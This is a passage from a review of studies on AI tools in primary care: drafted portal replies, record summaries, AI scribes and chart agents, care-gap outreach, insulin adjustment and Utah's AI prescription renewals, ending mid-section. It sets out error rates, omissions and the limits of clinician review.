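In Afshar and colleagues' study, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. At UC San Diego, physicians tended to keep the pleasantries and change the substance. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues that timed different kinds of edit. Corrections to clinical interpretation took the longest per message, but scheduling corrections were so common that they took the most time overall. Giving the tool better information about the clinic's appointments could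 probably prevent many scheduling corrections, which would leave clinicians more time for clinical corrections.

### Errors in Stanford's live drafts

The largest collection of live drafts comes from Stanford Health Care. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) assembled 146,681 sets, each with a patient's message, the AI draft and the reply a clinician sent. The messages come from 11 specialties, including family medicine, and cover three months from October 2024.

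Chen and colleagues didn't look for errors in all of these. They used 1,000 sets to build a list of error types. Physicians and researchers proposed the first version, a language model suggested additions as it worked through the messages, and a physician settled the final list of 59 specific errors in five categories. A language model then checked another 1,570 drafts in two steps:

1. It read the patient's message, the draft, some details from the record and up to five similar past messages with the replies that clinicians had written. It decided whether the draft contained an error and explained why.
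2. If it found an error, it chose the matching types from the list.

The past replies show the model how clinicians at Stanford handle such messages. To test the method, a physician independently reviewed 100 of the drafts. The table shows how many had each kind of error.

| Category | Physician | Language model with past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 54 | 36 |
| Communication quality and readability | 16 | 32 |
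| Bias and stigmatisation | 2 | 4 |
| Accessibility | 1 | 0 |
| Privacy and security | 0 | 7 |
| Any error | 57 | 36 |

The language model judged wording too strictly and medical content too leniently. It also tended to miss drafts that broke local working rules, which staff often know but have not written down. It found 59 of the 102 specific errors the physician identified, compared with 30 when it worked without past replies. More than half of the errors it reported (75 of 134) weren't on the physician's list.

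Chen and colleagues deliberately included many drafts that the software had flagged, so the 57% isn't an estimate for all drafts. The language model passed 64 of the 100 drafts, yet the physician must have found errors in at least 21 of those 64. A clinic that used such a checker to decide which drafts need a careful reading would therefore miss many errors. Only one physician judged the drafts, so that judgement isn't a perfect standard either.

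Chen and colleagues also compared the drafts that clinicians used, 132 of the 1,570, with those they did not use. The software found 36 errors in the used drafts, or 0.27 per draft, and 989 in the other 1,438, or 0.69 per draft. The used drafts were much less likely to give an incomplete answer, contain another patient's data or greet the patient by the wrong name.

A few errors were slightly more common in the used drafts, including failure to direct a patient to more urgent care and missing advice about when to seek help. Both are omissions, like the errors in two of the flawed drafts in Biro and colleagues' experiment. The differences were about one percentage point or less, which is at most one or two of the 132 used drafts. They fit the pattern from the experiments but would be weak evidence alone.

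Chen and colleagues counted these errors in the drafts, not in the replies that patients received, so clinicians who started with a flawed draft may have corrected it before sending. Their study shows that clinicians avoid many bad drafts, but it doesn't show how often they miss errors in the drafts they choose.

### Dartmouth's estimate of editing

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) is a separate study with a similar number of messages. It used about 146,000 primary care conversations involving 10,105 patients of a rural health system. Clinicians wrote the replies during routine work between 2020 and 2024.

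Dartmouth's announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes a study of a portal that uses AI to draft responses, but according to the paper, the hospital network didn't allow live use of the models. The researchers produced the drafts later with their own test models, so no patient or clinician in the study's conversations saw them. The researchers used about 144,000 of the conversations for training and a few hundred messages for testing.

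Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how much editing each AI draft would need by comparing it with a clinician's reply to the same message. Software split the clinician's reply into sentences and checked whether the draft contained the content of each. Missing content counted as text the clinician would have to add, and leftover content in the draft as text to delete. The final score combines the two and runs from 0, when nothing matches, to 1, when no editing is needed.

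The best of the large commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions, included 43% of what the clinician wrote. But only 20% of its text matched the clinician's reply, so the clinician would have to delete most of the draft. The model's overall score was 0.26, which the researchers interpret as about 26% less editing. This was on 100 partly synthetic messages. On 300 real ones, the smaller models that the researchers could run on a secure server averaged between 0.09 and 0.14.

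These low scores don't mean the drafts are wrong, because two competent doctors may answer the same message very differently. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, it scored only 0.24.

The method also does not measure time. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses in Dartmouth's announcement that doctors would have to edit less than 30% of a draft to benefit substantially. Even the best drafts in the study were far from meeting that threshold.

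### The questions that drafts leave out

Doctors often can't answer a message until they know more. In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require a change of diet, whereas the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

Seegmiller and colleagues found that clinicians generally ask patients more questions than models do. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medicines in 30%, compared with 2% and 5% for models without special instructions or training. These models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 34% of replies. Some of the clinicians were paid experts with more time than usual and a list of topics to consider, so doctors probably ask fewer questions on a busy day. Special training raised the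 models' rates of asking about symptoms and medicines to 29% and 20%, so developers can fix at least part of the problem.

The Ohio State analysis shows that asking more questions isn't enough. Two primary care physicians judged 201 of the pilot's drafts against a standard framework for talking to patients. They rated information gathering as a weakness in 60 drafts and a strength in 43. In some drafts, the AI asked about a side issue and ignored the main problem, while in others it asked for something the patient had already made clear. It could also move on too early, as in one draft where it agreed to a patient's request for a particular blood test when a doctor would first have needed more history and an assessment. If a clinician approved that reply, the clinic would have to order the test or explain why it had changed its decision.

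Many drafts also missed the point of the message. For example, one draft answered a question about donating a kidney with information about donating blood. At least one weakness appeared in 73% of the drafts. The reviewers would still have used all or part of about 57% of the drafts for general messages and 45% of those for clerical requests. They saw only the message and the draft, so they couldn't tell whether a draft contradicted the record.

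The pilot used GPT-3.5, and newer models with access to the notes would probably do better. But they would still lack facts that aren't in the record and that only the patient can supply, such as whether the patient with nausea might be pregnant.

### A chatbot that answers patients directly

UC San Diego has also tested a tool that replies without waiting for a clinician. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 that was placed next to patients' test results. Patients could ask it what a result meant and get an immediate answer in plain language. Its instructions were to rely only on the results provided and never to invent any.

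Patients tested the chatbot in a separate copy of the portal that contained their real data. Of 211 people who agreed to take part, 131 completed a survey. They gave the chatbot an average usability score of 81 out of 100, and 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. Participants were mostly older and well educated, and had volunteered to try an AI tool.

The survey can't show whether the chatbot's answers were right. The research team reviewed some for accuracy at the start, but after that nobody logged the answers or systematically checked them for errors. In the paper's example, a patient whose colonoscopy had found several polyps asked how worried to be. Tai-Seale and colleagues comment that such a patient should know one polyp, though benign, was large enough to need continued surveillance. A patient who doesn't know to ask about follow-up may never learn this, and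 no doctor reads the exchange to add it.

Humans still check the chatbot, but earlier, as a form of advance authorisation. Engineers and quality managers review its instructions before release. The vendor, Epic, has since added thousands of simulated conversations with invented patients. Another AI system grades the chatbot's answers, and people periodically audit the grader.

Such testing can reveal a recurring fault before any patient sees it, which per-message approval can't do. But the audits Tai-Seale and colleagues describe check the grader's work on simulated conversations, and Basu and colleagues found that made-up messages can be much easier for a model than real ones. To find errors in what real patients read, a clinic would also have to keep the actual answers and have someone review a sample.

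### Why most drafts go unused

A use rate of 20% might mean that clinicians review drafts carefully and reject the bad ones, that the drafts are so poor that clinicians have stopped looking at them, or that nobody needed the drafts. There is evidence for all three explanations.

The New York tool wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. A patient who writes "thank you" doesn't need an answer, and staff may deal with other messages by phone. But unanswered messages can't explain the low use at Stanford, where clinicians used about 8% of the drafts, because Chen and colleagues analysed only messages that a clinician had answered.

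Draft quality matters. In New York, better instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) found that clinicians rated replies from two hospital-run models above Epic's drafts and expected them to need less editing. The comparison covered only 51 messages, and the models differed less in correctness than in completeness and empathy. At Ohio State, two of the six physicians left the pilot early, and the other four all voted against adopting the tool. They felt that reviewing and editing the drafts added to their mental effort, and that features already in the record could do much the same thing.

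Personal taste also affects which drafts people will use. The two Ohio State reviewers agreed only modestly on which general drafts they would use, and in New York, physicians preferred shorter drafts while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. A doctor may therefore reject a safe draft because it isn't written the way she would write it.

The lower error rate among the drafts Stanford clinicians used is the best sign that clinicians screen out some faulty drafts. But they can see at a glance that a draft greets the wrong person, and a low use rate doesn't show that they check for omissions.

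Low use also protects patients, but that protection may not last. Suppose Stanford's clinicians used 40% of the 1,570 drafts, with the same error rate as in the drafts they use now. They would start from about 630 drafts containing roughly 170 errors, compared with 36 today. Better drafts would contain fewer errors, but clinicians would also use more of them. A clinic whose use rate rises should therefore check a sample of the replies it sends against the patients' records.

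### What approving a message involves

Suppose the invented patient with diabetes replies to the clinic's message about screening. She says she'll take the stool kit and that the bleeding she mentioned in September has mostly stopped. The AI drafts a warm reply that thanks her and promises to post the kit.

To check the facts, the clinician has to find the September message in the record and see what the patient reported and what the clinic told her. The drafting tool may not have read that conversation if it is closed. A kit is still the wrong test because of the bleeding, so the clinician has to remove the promise from the draft.

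The clinic also has to judge how soon she needs care. Slight bleeding that has nearly stopped may be able to wait a few days for an appointment, but heavy bleeding or faintness could not. AI may help put urgent messages at the top of the inbox. Bruce (2026), in *Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages*, reports that when Mass General Brigham tested six models on 1,303 messages, GPT-5 missed none of the 134 urgent ones. That is far better than the newer GPT-5.5 did on Basu and colleagues' Medicaid messages. The two studies had different patients and looked for different things, so a clinic would need to test a model on its own messages and count the false alarms as well. Even accurate flagging wouldn't correct a draft that offers the wrong test.

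The clinician also has to consider what the draft leaves out. This one has no questions about how much blood there was, when the patient last saw it, whether she has lost weight or whether she takes a blood thinner. It also has no advice on what to do if the bleeding returns.

Finally, someone has to handle whatever comes back after a message is sent. In Seegmiller and colleagues' study, models without special instructions included statements about coordinating care, such as a promise to get in touch after a test, in 78% of drafts, while clinicians included them in 45% of replies. Each promise creates work that the model won't do. If a clinician sends a message on Friday afternoon asking a patient about her bleeding, her answer may arrive that evening and go unread until Monday. The clinician needs to know who will read the answer before sending the question, and should tell the patient in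 the same message whom to call if she gets worse in the meantime.

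## Pre-visit summaries and chart updates in working clinics

A pre-visit summary condenses years of notes, results and letters, and a clinician can tell what it has left out only by rereading them. This takes longer than checking a drafted reply, which answers a single message that the clinician can read in under a minute. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven UK primary care doctors wrote 70 simulated records, each covering a patient's ten latest contacts with a practice. Doctors new to a record took a median of seven minutes to read it, and a standard UK appointment lasts ten minutes. GPT-4 typically produced a summary in 16 seconds.

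Invented facts are easier to catch than omissions, because a reviewer can check each statement in the summary against the record. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmitEHR* that reviewers have no such list of statements to check when looking for omissions. They have to go through the record, decide which facts matter and check whether the summary covers them. In the 5,000 hospital stays that Lin and colleagues collected, the notes for an average stay ran to about 580 sentences.

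### How often summaries leave things out

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians at UC San Diego try Epic's summary tool on recent patients' records before the health system began using it. Six worked in emergency medicine and four in primary care. Their comments on 147 summaries included 46 reports of missing information and five of invented or wrong information. One summary left out that a patient was having tests for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the tool had read. Another described a narrowed heart valve as "moderate" when a cardiologist had called it "severe", which could lead a doctor to treat the patient less urgently.

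The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could take in so little text that one summary covered only two notes. Newer models can take in far more, which should have removed that cause of omissions but wouldn't have prevented the one about the transplant.

In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025) followed 22 volunteer clinicians at NYU Langone in New York who began using Epic's summaries before outpatient visits in November 2024. The clinicians rated 60.6% of 444 summaries as useful and accurate. One summary wrongly stated that a patient was not taking an anticoagulant, a medicine that prevents blood clots. Clinicians also reported several errors that turned out to be correct facts they had overlooked in the record.

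Five of the 22 clinicians said they sometimes skipped the full notes and relied on the summary. Average review time per visit fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds to 3 minutes 4 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance.

The table also includes two studies of hospital care. Williams and colleagues (2025) examined summaries of 100 emergency visits in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* and judged that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

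| Study | Summaries | Omissions | Invented or wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahl and colleagues | 147 with written comments | 46 comments | 5 comments |
| Silberlust and colleagues | 444 rated by users | 19.3% too short or missing something important | 2.9% |
| Williams and colleagues | 100 by GPT-4 | In 47% of summaries | In 42% of summaries |
| Lin and colleagues | 25 by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 per summary | Not counted |

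The last figure is so high partly because software told the reviewers where to look. It works like this:

1. A model learns from past hospital stays which sentences in the notes doctors tended to cover in their own summaries.
2. For a new patient, it ranks every sentence in the notes and keeps the top 100.
3. A language model checks whether the AI summary covers each of these.
4. The software lists the uncovered sentences as possible omissions.

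Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 stays. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 per stay as clinically meaningful. The whole check took under 20 seconds and cost at most 13 cents a summary.

The physicians in San Diego, who had no such list, reported about one omission for every three summaries. The difference between the two studies' results is consistent with the suspicion that readers notice only a minority of omissions without help, but it doesn't measure how much they miss, because the studies used different models, patients and standards.

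The software learned from what doctors chose to include, so it probably omits what they tend to omit. It also reads only clinical notes, so it would miss the blood in her stool that the invented patient with diabetes reported in a portal message. A version for primary care would have to read closed messages as well.

Doctors also omit important information from their summaries, and clinicians who compared both kinds for Shemtob and colleagues found GPT-4 less likely to do so. The clinicians still rated the doctors' summaries slightly higher overall (7.39 out of 10, against 7.00), and GPT-4 included much more needless detail. Reviewers found inaccuracies about equally often, 11 times in the AI summaries and 12 times in the doctors'.

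Those records were short and tidy, and the raters, who were also the study's authors, could tell who had written a summary about 90% of the time. The comparison is still a fair challenge to anyone who would do without AI summaries, because for many patients the realistic alternative is a clinician skimming the record in a hurry. Before they had the tool, the New York clinicians spent a little over three minutes on each record.

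### Epic's visit preparation

Asking the patient can help fill gaps in an incomplete record. Epic's redesigned outpatient visit, Ergo Visit, combines the patient's answers with the record, according to Fierce Healthcare's report on the company's August 2026 user meeting. Before the appointment, the assistant Emmie talks with the patient through the portal, while Art summarises the record. Together they produce a list of possible topics for the physician. During the visit, Art can listen, draft the note and prepare other documentation for the clinician to review.

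The full arrangement is still new. In August it was live at Ochsner Health and with five physicians in Epic's Garden Plot programme. The summaries alone are much more common, with more than 300 organisations using them by Epic's own count. Epic also says that when summaries drew on other health systems' notes, 68% of the users it surveyed found information they would otherwise have missed.

The survey is also the vendor's own, and its result is weak evidence about omissions. Doctors can easily notice a useful fact in a summary but not one that is missing, so they could be sincerely pleased with a tool that often leaves things out.

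For the invented patient, the interview could matter more than the summary. If Emmie asks the patient what is worrying her, she may mention the bleeding again, even if Art has left out her September message. That would work best if the doctor could see her own words, because a topic list that turns "blood in my stool" into "bowel concerns" would lose the detail that makes the stool kit the wrong test.

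### Patients interviewed by AI in a Boston clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE conducted this kind of interview with real patients and told them the possible diagnoses itself while a physician watched. Its restricted version, g-AMIE, instead withheld individual advice until a physician had reviewed the case.

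The study took place between April and November 2025 at a large primary care practice in Boston. It enrolled adults with an urgent appointment for a single complaint, and 100 of them completed a conversation with AMIE. The researchers excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or needed emergency care. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer, and they tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent patients.

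Each case went as follows:

1. Up to five days before the appointment, the patient described the problem to AMIE in a text chat. AMIE couldn't see the patient's record.
2. An internal medicine physician watched the chat live through a shared screen. The physician had to step in if someone was at risk of harm, the patient became very distressed, AMIE might cause clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop.
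3. AMIE finished by presenting possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss at the appointment. The supervising physician then spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.
4. Research staff emailed the transcript and a summary to the clinician who would see the patient.
5. Eight weeks after the visit, three doctors used the patient's chart to settle on a final diagnosis.

No supervisor had to stop a chat, but with only 100 chats, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Supervisors spoke up three times: to rule out a possible emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE after it mistook a past operation for an upcoming one.

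AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who went on to their appointment, and its top three included it for 75%. Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians'. They saw no significant difference in the safety or appropriateness of the treatment plans, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of examining the patient, reading the record and having AMIE's transcript.

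In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to review AMIE's material before the visit. Emailing the material caused some of the delay, so a system built into the record should do better. But a patient who has spent half an hour explaining her symptoms to an AI system may reasonably believe that her doctor has read her account, and may not repeat it.

In the other 44 surveys, clinicians found the material helpful 75% of the time. In interviews, they described spending less of the visit gathering information and more of it verifying what AMIE had gathered. Brodeur and colleagues didn't measure how well the clinicians verified it. AMIE's confidence would have been a poor guide, since it rose during conversations but was unrelated to whether the diagnosis was right.

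Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study. The study measured the safety of AMIE with a physician watching every chat in full. Few clinics could afford that, so most would have to rely on someone reading the transcript later.

### From a recorded visit to chart entries

During the visit, an AI scribe records the conversation and drafts the clinical note. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found errors in the output of every product it tested, though some made far more than others. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, argue that clinicians are a fragile safeguard against such errors. They usually check the note from memory after the patient has gone, sometimes after several similar appointments. An AI scribe might also turn something the doctor was only considering into a firm plan, and a colleague who wasn't in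 the room has little chance of spotting that when reading the note later.

Hyperscribe goes further than most AI scribes, because it produces changes to the chart as well as text. Canvas Medical, the record company run by Adam Farren, developed it, and Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, describe four stages:

1. Software transcribes the conversation and labels the speakers.
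2. A language model picks out instructions, such as recording a diagnosis or prescribing a medicine.
3. It fills in the details of each instruction and matches them to standard medical codes.
4. It uses the patient's chart to turn the instruction into a command that the record can carry out.

Hyperscribe can only use commands from a fixed list, such as adding a condition to the patient's problem list or creating a medication order. This prevents some unexpected actions and makes it easier to trace a mistake to the stage that caused it, but a command from the list can still contain incorrect information.

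The agent also works through the recording in short segments and can revise earlier entries after each one. This is sensible because a patient may say something near the end that changes how an earlier symptom should be interpreted. But an entry the clinician checked halfway through the visit may be different by the end, so the final version is the one to approve.

Shah and colleagues tested Hyperscribe on 823 cases, 736 of them from real visits by 168 patients. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 scoring guides, two for each case, describing what a good entry should contain. The researchers kept a guide only if the clinician's favourite output scored higher on it than their least favourite. A language model then used the guides to score seven versions of the agent.

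The median score rose from 84% to 95%. Nearly all of the improvement came when the developers switched to newer language models. Their earlier changes to instructions and data formats had made hardly any difference. In the final version, a quarter of the outputs still scored 80% or less.

Shah and colleagues also analysed 107 pieces of feedback from clinicians who used Hyperscribe with patients between September and December 2025. The most common complaints, in 42 entries, were about the chart changes, including treatment plans that were far too short. Eight entries were about confusion over who had said what. One clinician called a patient's history "near perfect", except that Hyperscribe had recorded the father's psychiatric problems as the patient's.

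A psychiatric diagnosis attributed to the wrong person is particularly hard to catch. The diagnosis is a valid command, and in this case the words were in the conversation and everything around them was right. The error could also stay in the patient's record for years. The developers rewrote the instructions to distinguish patients, clinicians and relatives, and switched to transcription software that was better at telling speakers apart. Complaints of this kind then fell to two. Clinicians who wrote the scoring guides noticed a related fault, in which a doctor's anecdote about their own life became part of the patient's history. The developers also list a possible mixing of different patients' data, but the cause was unclear.

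Canvas Medical paid for the research, and four of the nine authors are its employees or contractors. The larger limitation is that the study scored Hyperscribe's outputs but didn't test whether clinicians caught the errors in them. The father's history came to light because somebody noticed and reported it. Any errors that clinicians approved without noticing are missing from the 107 entries.

### Feedback falls as use becomes routine

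Over the three months, the share of Hyperscribe feedback that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%, and the share that included positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. Shah and colleagues see this as a sign that their fixes worked. The higher test scores support this interpretation, but users may also have stopped bothering to report errors.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that searches and summarises records at a hospital in Brussels. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians held 482 conversations with it. The hospital then opened it to everyone, and 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations over five months. Use was steady, and more than half of the clinicians used the assistant at least once a week, but the hospital received less feedback than during the pilot. Griot and colleagues conclude that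 people report less once a tool becomes routine, and that hospitals need automated monitoring as well as user feedback.

A clinic that counts complaints could therefore conclude that its summaries are safe when clinicians have only grown used to them. Ratings can also mislead, as in San Diego, where physicians sometimes rated a summary positively and then described its problems in the comment box. A better check would be to compare a few full records with their summaries each month, including summaries that nobody complained about.

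### What approving a summary or chart change requires

Links to the source make a summary much quicker to check. Scout, a search and summary tool at Duke University's health system, cites a source for every claim, and clicking a citation opens an "evidence card" with the original note or result. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which Scout cut clinicians' task time by 37.6%, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. A manual check of 187 of its claims found nothing invented.

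A link can't lead to something the summary leaves out, and it can make a wrong conclusion look well supported, as the dermatology experiment with citations suggested. While testing a discharge summary, Duke also found that the model sometimes misread descriptions of medicine doses and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistake. The team caught it before anyone used the summary for patient care, and told Scout to copy doses word for word and never calculate them.

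The clinician also needs to know what the tool searched. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out Scout's option to search a patient's whole history, partly because a full-history task typically cost $1.51, compared with 13 cents for the past 30 days. The replacement covers two years, although users can still enter earlier dates by hand. If the invented patient had a colonoscopy eight years ago, a two-year search would miss it even with the report in her notes. Her doctor would know to look further if the summary read "No colonoscopy found in notes since 2024", but not if it read "No colonoscopy on file".

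Before relying on a patient's pre-visit summary, the doctor should open the source of any fact that will affect a decision, check which dates and kinds of document the tool covered, and read any list of possible omissions. The doctor should then ask the patient whether anything else has been bothering her. This question takes a few seconds and is the only one of these checks that can find something missing from the record.

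Some of the checking can happen before a summary exists. Duke's clinicians can save and share requests, such as one for a particular kind of summary. Anyone who writes a request for personal use must check every output. To be shared with about five people, a request must succeed in more than 85% of assessments of accuracy, completeness and relevance, across at least five patients. Wider use requires at least 30 test runs, and use across the health system requires central approval and continuing audits. By August 2026, two of 752 saved requests had passed that last stage.

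Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated these thresholds. Five patients is a small test, because a fault that affects one record in ten has a 59% chance of not appearing in any of the five. The colleagues who share a request at that stage therefore still need to check its output.

Changes to the chart need a stricter check than a summary that the doctor reads once, because other people will rely on them. Preston and colleagues want organisations to decide when clinicians review changes, how much time they get, what they can consult, and how to resolve discrepancies between the note, the orders and the coded entries. For an agent like Hyperscribe, the screen could show each new diagnosis, medicine or allergy beside the words that prompted it and the name of the person who said them. The best time to confirm these entries is before the patient leaves, because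 she can point out mistakes such as her father's illness being recorded as hers. If nobody asks her, next year's summary may list the illness among her conditions and link to the mistaken chart entry as its source.

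## Trials and pilots of agents that close care gaps and adjust treatment

A mistaken diagnosis in the chart can also lead to unnecessary care, because clinics use charted diagnoses to decide who is overdue for a test. An agent that works through the list of overdue patients may contact or test the wrong people. Mistakes are harder to stop when the agent acts by itself within preset limits, as agents that adjust insulin or renew prescriptions are starting to do.

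### How software finds a care gap

Most clinics find care gaps with a fixed rule. For colorectal cancer screening, it might work like this:

1. Select everyone the guideline covers, such as adults aged 45 to 75.
2. Remove those for whom screening makes no sense, such as people who no longer have a colon.
3. Search the record for proof of screening that still counts. A normal colonoscopy counts for ten years, and the most common stool test for one.
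4. Flag everyone who remains.

The last step counts care as missing when the record has no proof of it. A language model can improve the search by reading letters and notes that a rule can't process. It could also misread "we discussed a colonoscopy" as a record of a completed one and close a gap that is real. Staff may discover a false flag when they phone the patient, but they won't catch a wrongly closed gap this way because they don't phone patients who have dropped off the list.

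In *Optimizing AI solutions for population health in primary care*, Basu, Bermudez-Canete and colleagues (2025) argue for AI that monitors all of a practice's patients between visits, using insurance claims, data from other providers and social service records as well as the practice's own records. In one of their examples, a patient's record shows a prescription for a chronic disease, but the claims show that the patient never collected it. The software alerts a practice manager, who finds out why.

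### Why many flagged gaps are false

Often the patient has had the care somewhere else, like the invented patient who had a colonoscopy in another state. The diagnosis behind the flag can also be wrong. Doctors prescribe metformin for both diabetes and polycystic ovary syndrome, so a rule that infers diabetes from the medicine would flag some women for HbA1c tests they don't need. A billing code entered to justify a diabetes test can have the same effect.

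Other patients have declined. If the doctor recorded that decision only in a free-text note, the rule will keep flagging the patient. The flag is accurate, but sending another reminder would disregard the patient's decision.

A clinic that is good at screening will get a worse list. Suppose 1,000 patients are eligible, 700 of them are up to date, and the record lacks proof for 15% of those 700. A rule that finds every real gap will flag 300 people who need screening and 105 who don't, so 26% of its flags are false. If the clinic raises the number who are up to date to 900, the rule will flag 100 real gaps and 135 false ones, and 57% of its flags will be false. The general formula is:

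false share of flags = (up to date × share without proof) ÷ (up to date × share without proof + overdue)

These numbers are invented, but a clinic can estimate its own figures by phoning a random sample of flagged patients. Basu and colleagues warn that clinicians document care inconsistently, which makes such software less accurate. They do not report a measured error rate for finding gaps, and they call for trials that would also examine alert fatigue.

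Clinicians already dismiss many of the reminders that older record software shows them. The share they dismiss, called the override rate, is as ambiguous as the rejection rate for an agent's proposals. In the second example, a doctor who dismissed 57% of the flags might have been right every time, or might have dismissed them at random and ignored 57 of the 100 real gaps.

### What to check before contacting the patient

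Before a message goes out, someone should confirm that the patient has the relevant condition or is in the relevant age group, and look for a recorded refusal. The patient is often the best source on care given elsewhere, so wording the message as a question can be part of the check. If a patient has already had a colonoscopy, asking whether she has had one does little harm, but telling her she is overdue may worry her or lead to a second test.

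An order or a test kit needs more care because the clinician has to know whether the patient has symptoms, as the invented patient does, and who will act on the result. A patient with a positive stool test needs a colonoscopy, so a clinic should find out how long its patients would wait for a colonoscopy before it posts 500 kits.

### What outreach has achieved

The best evidence on AI outreach is mostly about how many people respond. Basu and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a chatbot for hereditary cancer risk guided more than 3,000 primary care patients towards genetic counselling and testing, and did about as well as existing manual methods. They also cite a study in which a multilingual AI agent contacted people about colorectal screening, and Spanish speakers were more likely to take up a stool test. This is encouraging because English-language reminders may fail to reach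 them.

But neither result shows whether the offers suited the people who accepted them. The invented patient accepted a stool kit despite her bleeding, and a study that counted acceptances would record her as a success.

A third study, also co-authored by Basu, measured health outcomes in Medicaid patients. Software gave primary care teams lists of people at rising risk, and the teams followed up. Compared with a matched group, patients in the programme had 22.9% fewer emergency visits and hospital stays for any cause, and 48.3% fewer hospital stays for conditions that good primary care can often keep under control. Patients weren't randomly assigned, so those who agreed to join may have differed from those who didn't. The AI chose whom to contact, but people provided the help, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that sends the messages itself.

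### Adjusting insulin within a doctor's plan

Acting on blood sugar readings is a stronger case for advance authorisation. The readings arrive daily, the right response is often a small change in dose, and the patient may not see a doctor for three months. An invented plan for long-acting insulin shows what a doctor might authorise:

- If morning glucose averages more than 130 mg/dL over three days, raise the dose by 2 units.
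- If any reading falls below 70, cut the dose by 10% and tell the clinic.
- Never exceed 40 units without asking the doctor.
- Make no change, and call the doctor, if the patient is vomiting, has started a steroid or has stopped sending readings.

As with the rule for HbA1c orders, ordinary software can apply the first three lines. The fourth needs a conversation with the patient.

The doctor also has to think of exceptions in advance. Basu and colleagues give the example of a patient on insulin who runs short of food at the end of the month and then risks dangerously low blood sugar. Their hypothetical plan would cut the dose only after a low reading. A doctor who knew about the patient's finances could have added a rule for the last week of the month or arranged help with food.

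Sharif Vakili, a primary care physician who runs the company UpDoc, told Healthcare Innovation about a randomised trial at Stanford some six years earlier. It tested a research system, older than both UpDoc and today's language models, that adjusted insulin for patients with uncontrolled diabetes. After two months, 81% of the patients whose insulin the system adjusted had their blood sugar under control, compared with 25% of those who received usual care.

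Vakili calls the result "not particularly mysterious", because patients in the first group had five times as many prescription adjustments with the same amount of staff labour. The trial is therefore good evidence that waiting for an appointment harms patients. It is weaker evidence about AI judgement, because the comparison group had far fewer adjustments of any kind. A nurse who phoned patients every few days and followed the same plan might have done as well, though this would have taken much more staff time.

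Vakili's account doesn't include the number of patients or how often their blood sugar fell too low, and both are important. Insulin can always lower blood sugar, so safety depends on how many patients' levels it lowers too far. Two months is also a short time in a disease that lasts for decades.

### UpDoc's remaining physician checks

UpDoc has announced FDA clearance for a commercial product that works in a similar way. Clearance usually means the FDA considers a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A clinic can't tell from the clearance how often physicians would catch the agent's mistakes.

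The doctor's plan covers the next six to twelve months, and the agent changes doses and arranges follow-up tests. Vakili says the agent must be connected to the record so the rest of the care team can see what it has done. Stanford Health Care, Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health are deploying the product.

Physicians at these systems still double-check the agent's work because, Vakili says, real-world settings always have "unknowns compared to study environments". Vakili didn't specify whether they check before or after the agent acts. If they check beforehand, the product is closer to per-action approval than its description suggests. This need not harm patients much, since a dose change that waits until the afternoon for a signature still happens far sooner than one delayed by three months.

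### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

In Utah, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. A doctor who knows the patient sets UpDoc's limits, but Doctronic negotiated its limits with the state, and they apply to every adult who uses its website. According to Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), 192 drugs are eligible, all for chronic conditions.

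Normally only a licensed prescriber can renew a prescription. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, the state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals, as long as the company keeps to the contract. The division makes a similar promise to any doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber, so a prescription can carry the name of a doctor who relied on the AI and had no contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue.

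A renewal goes through these steps:

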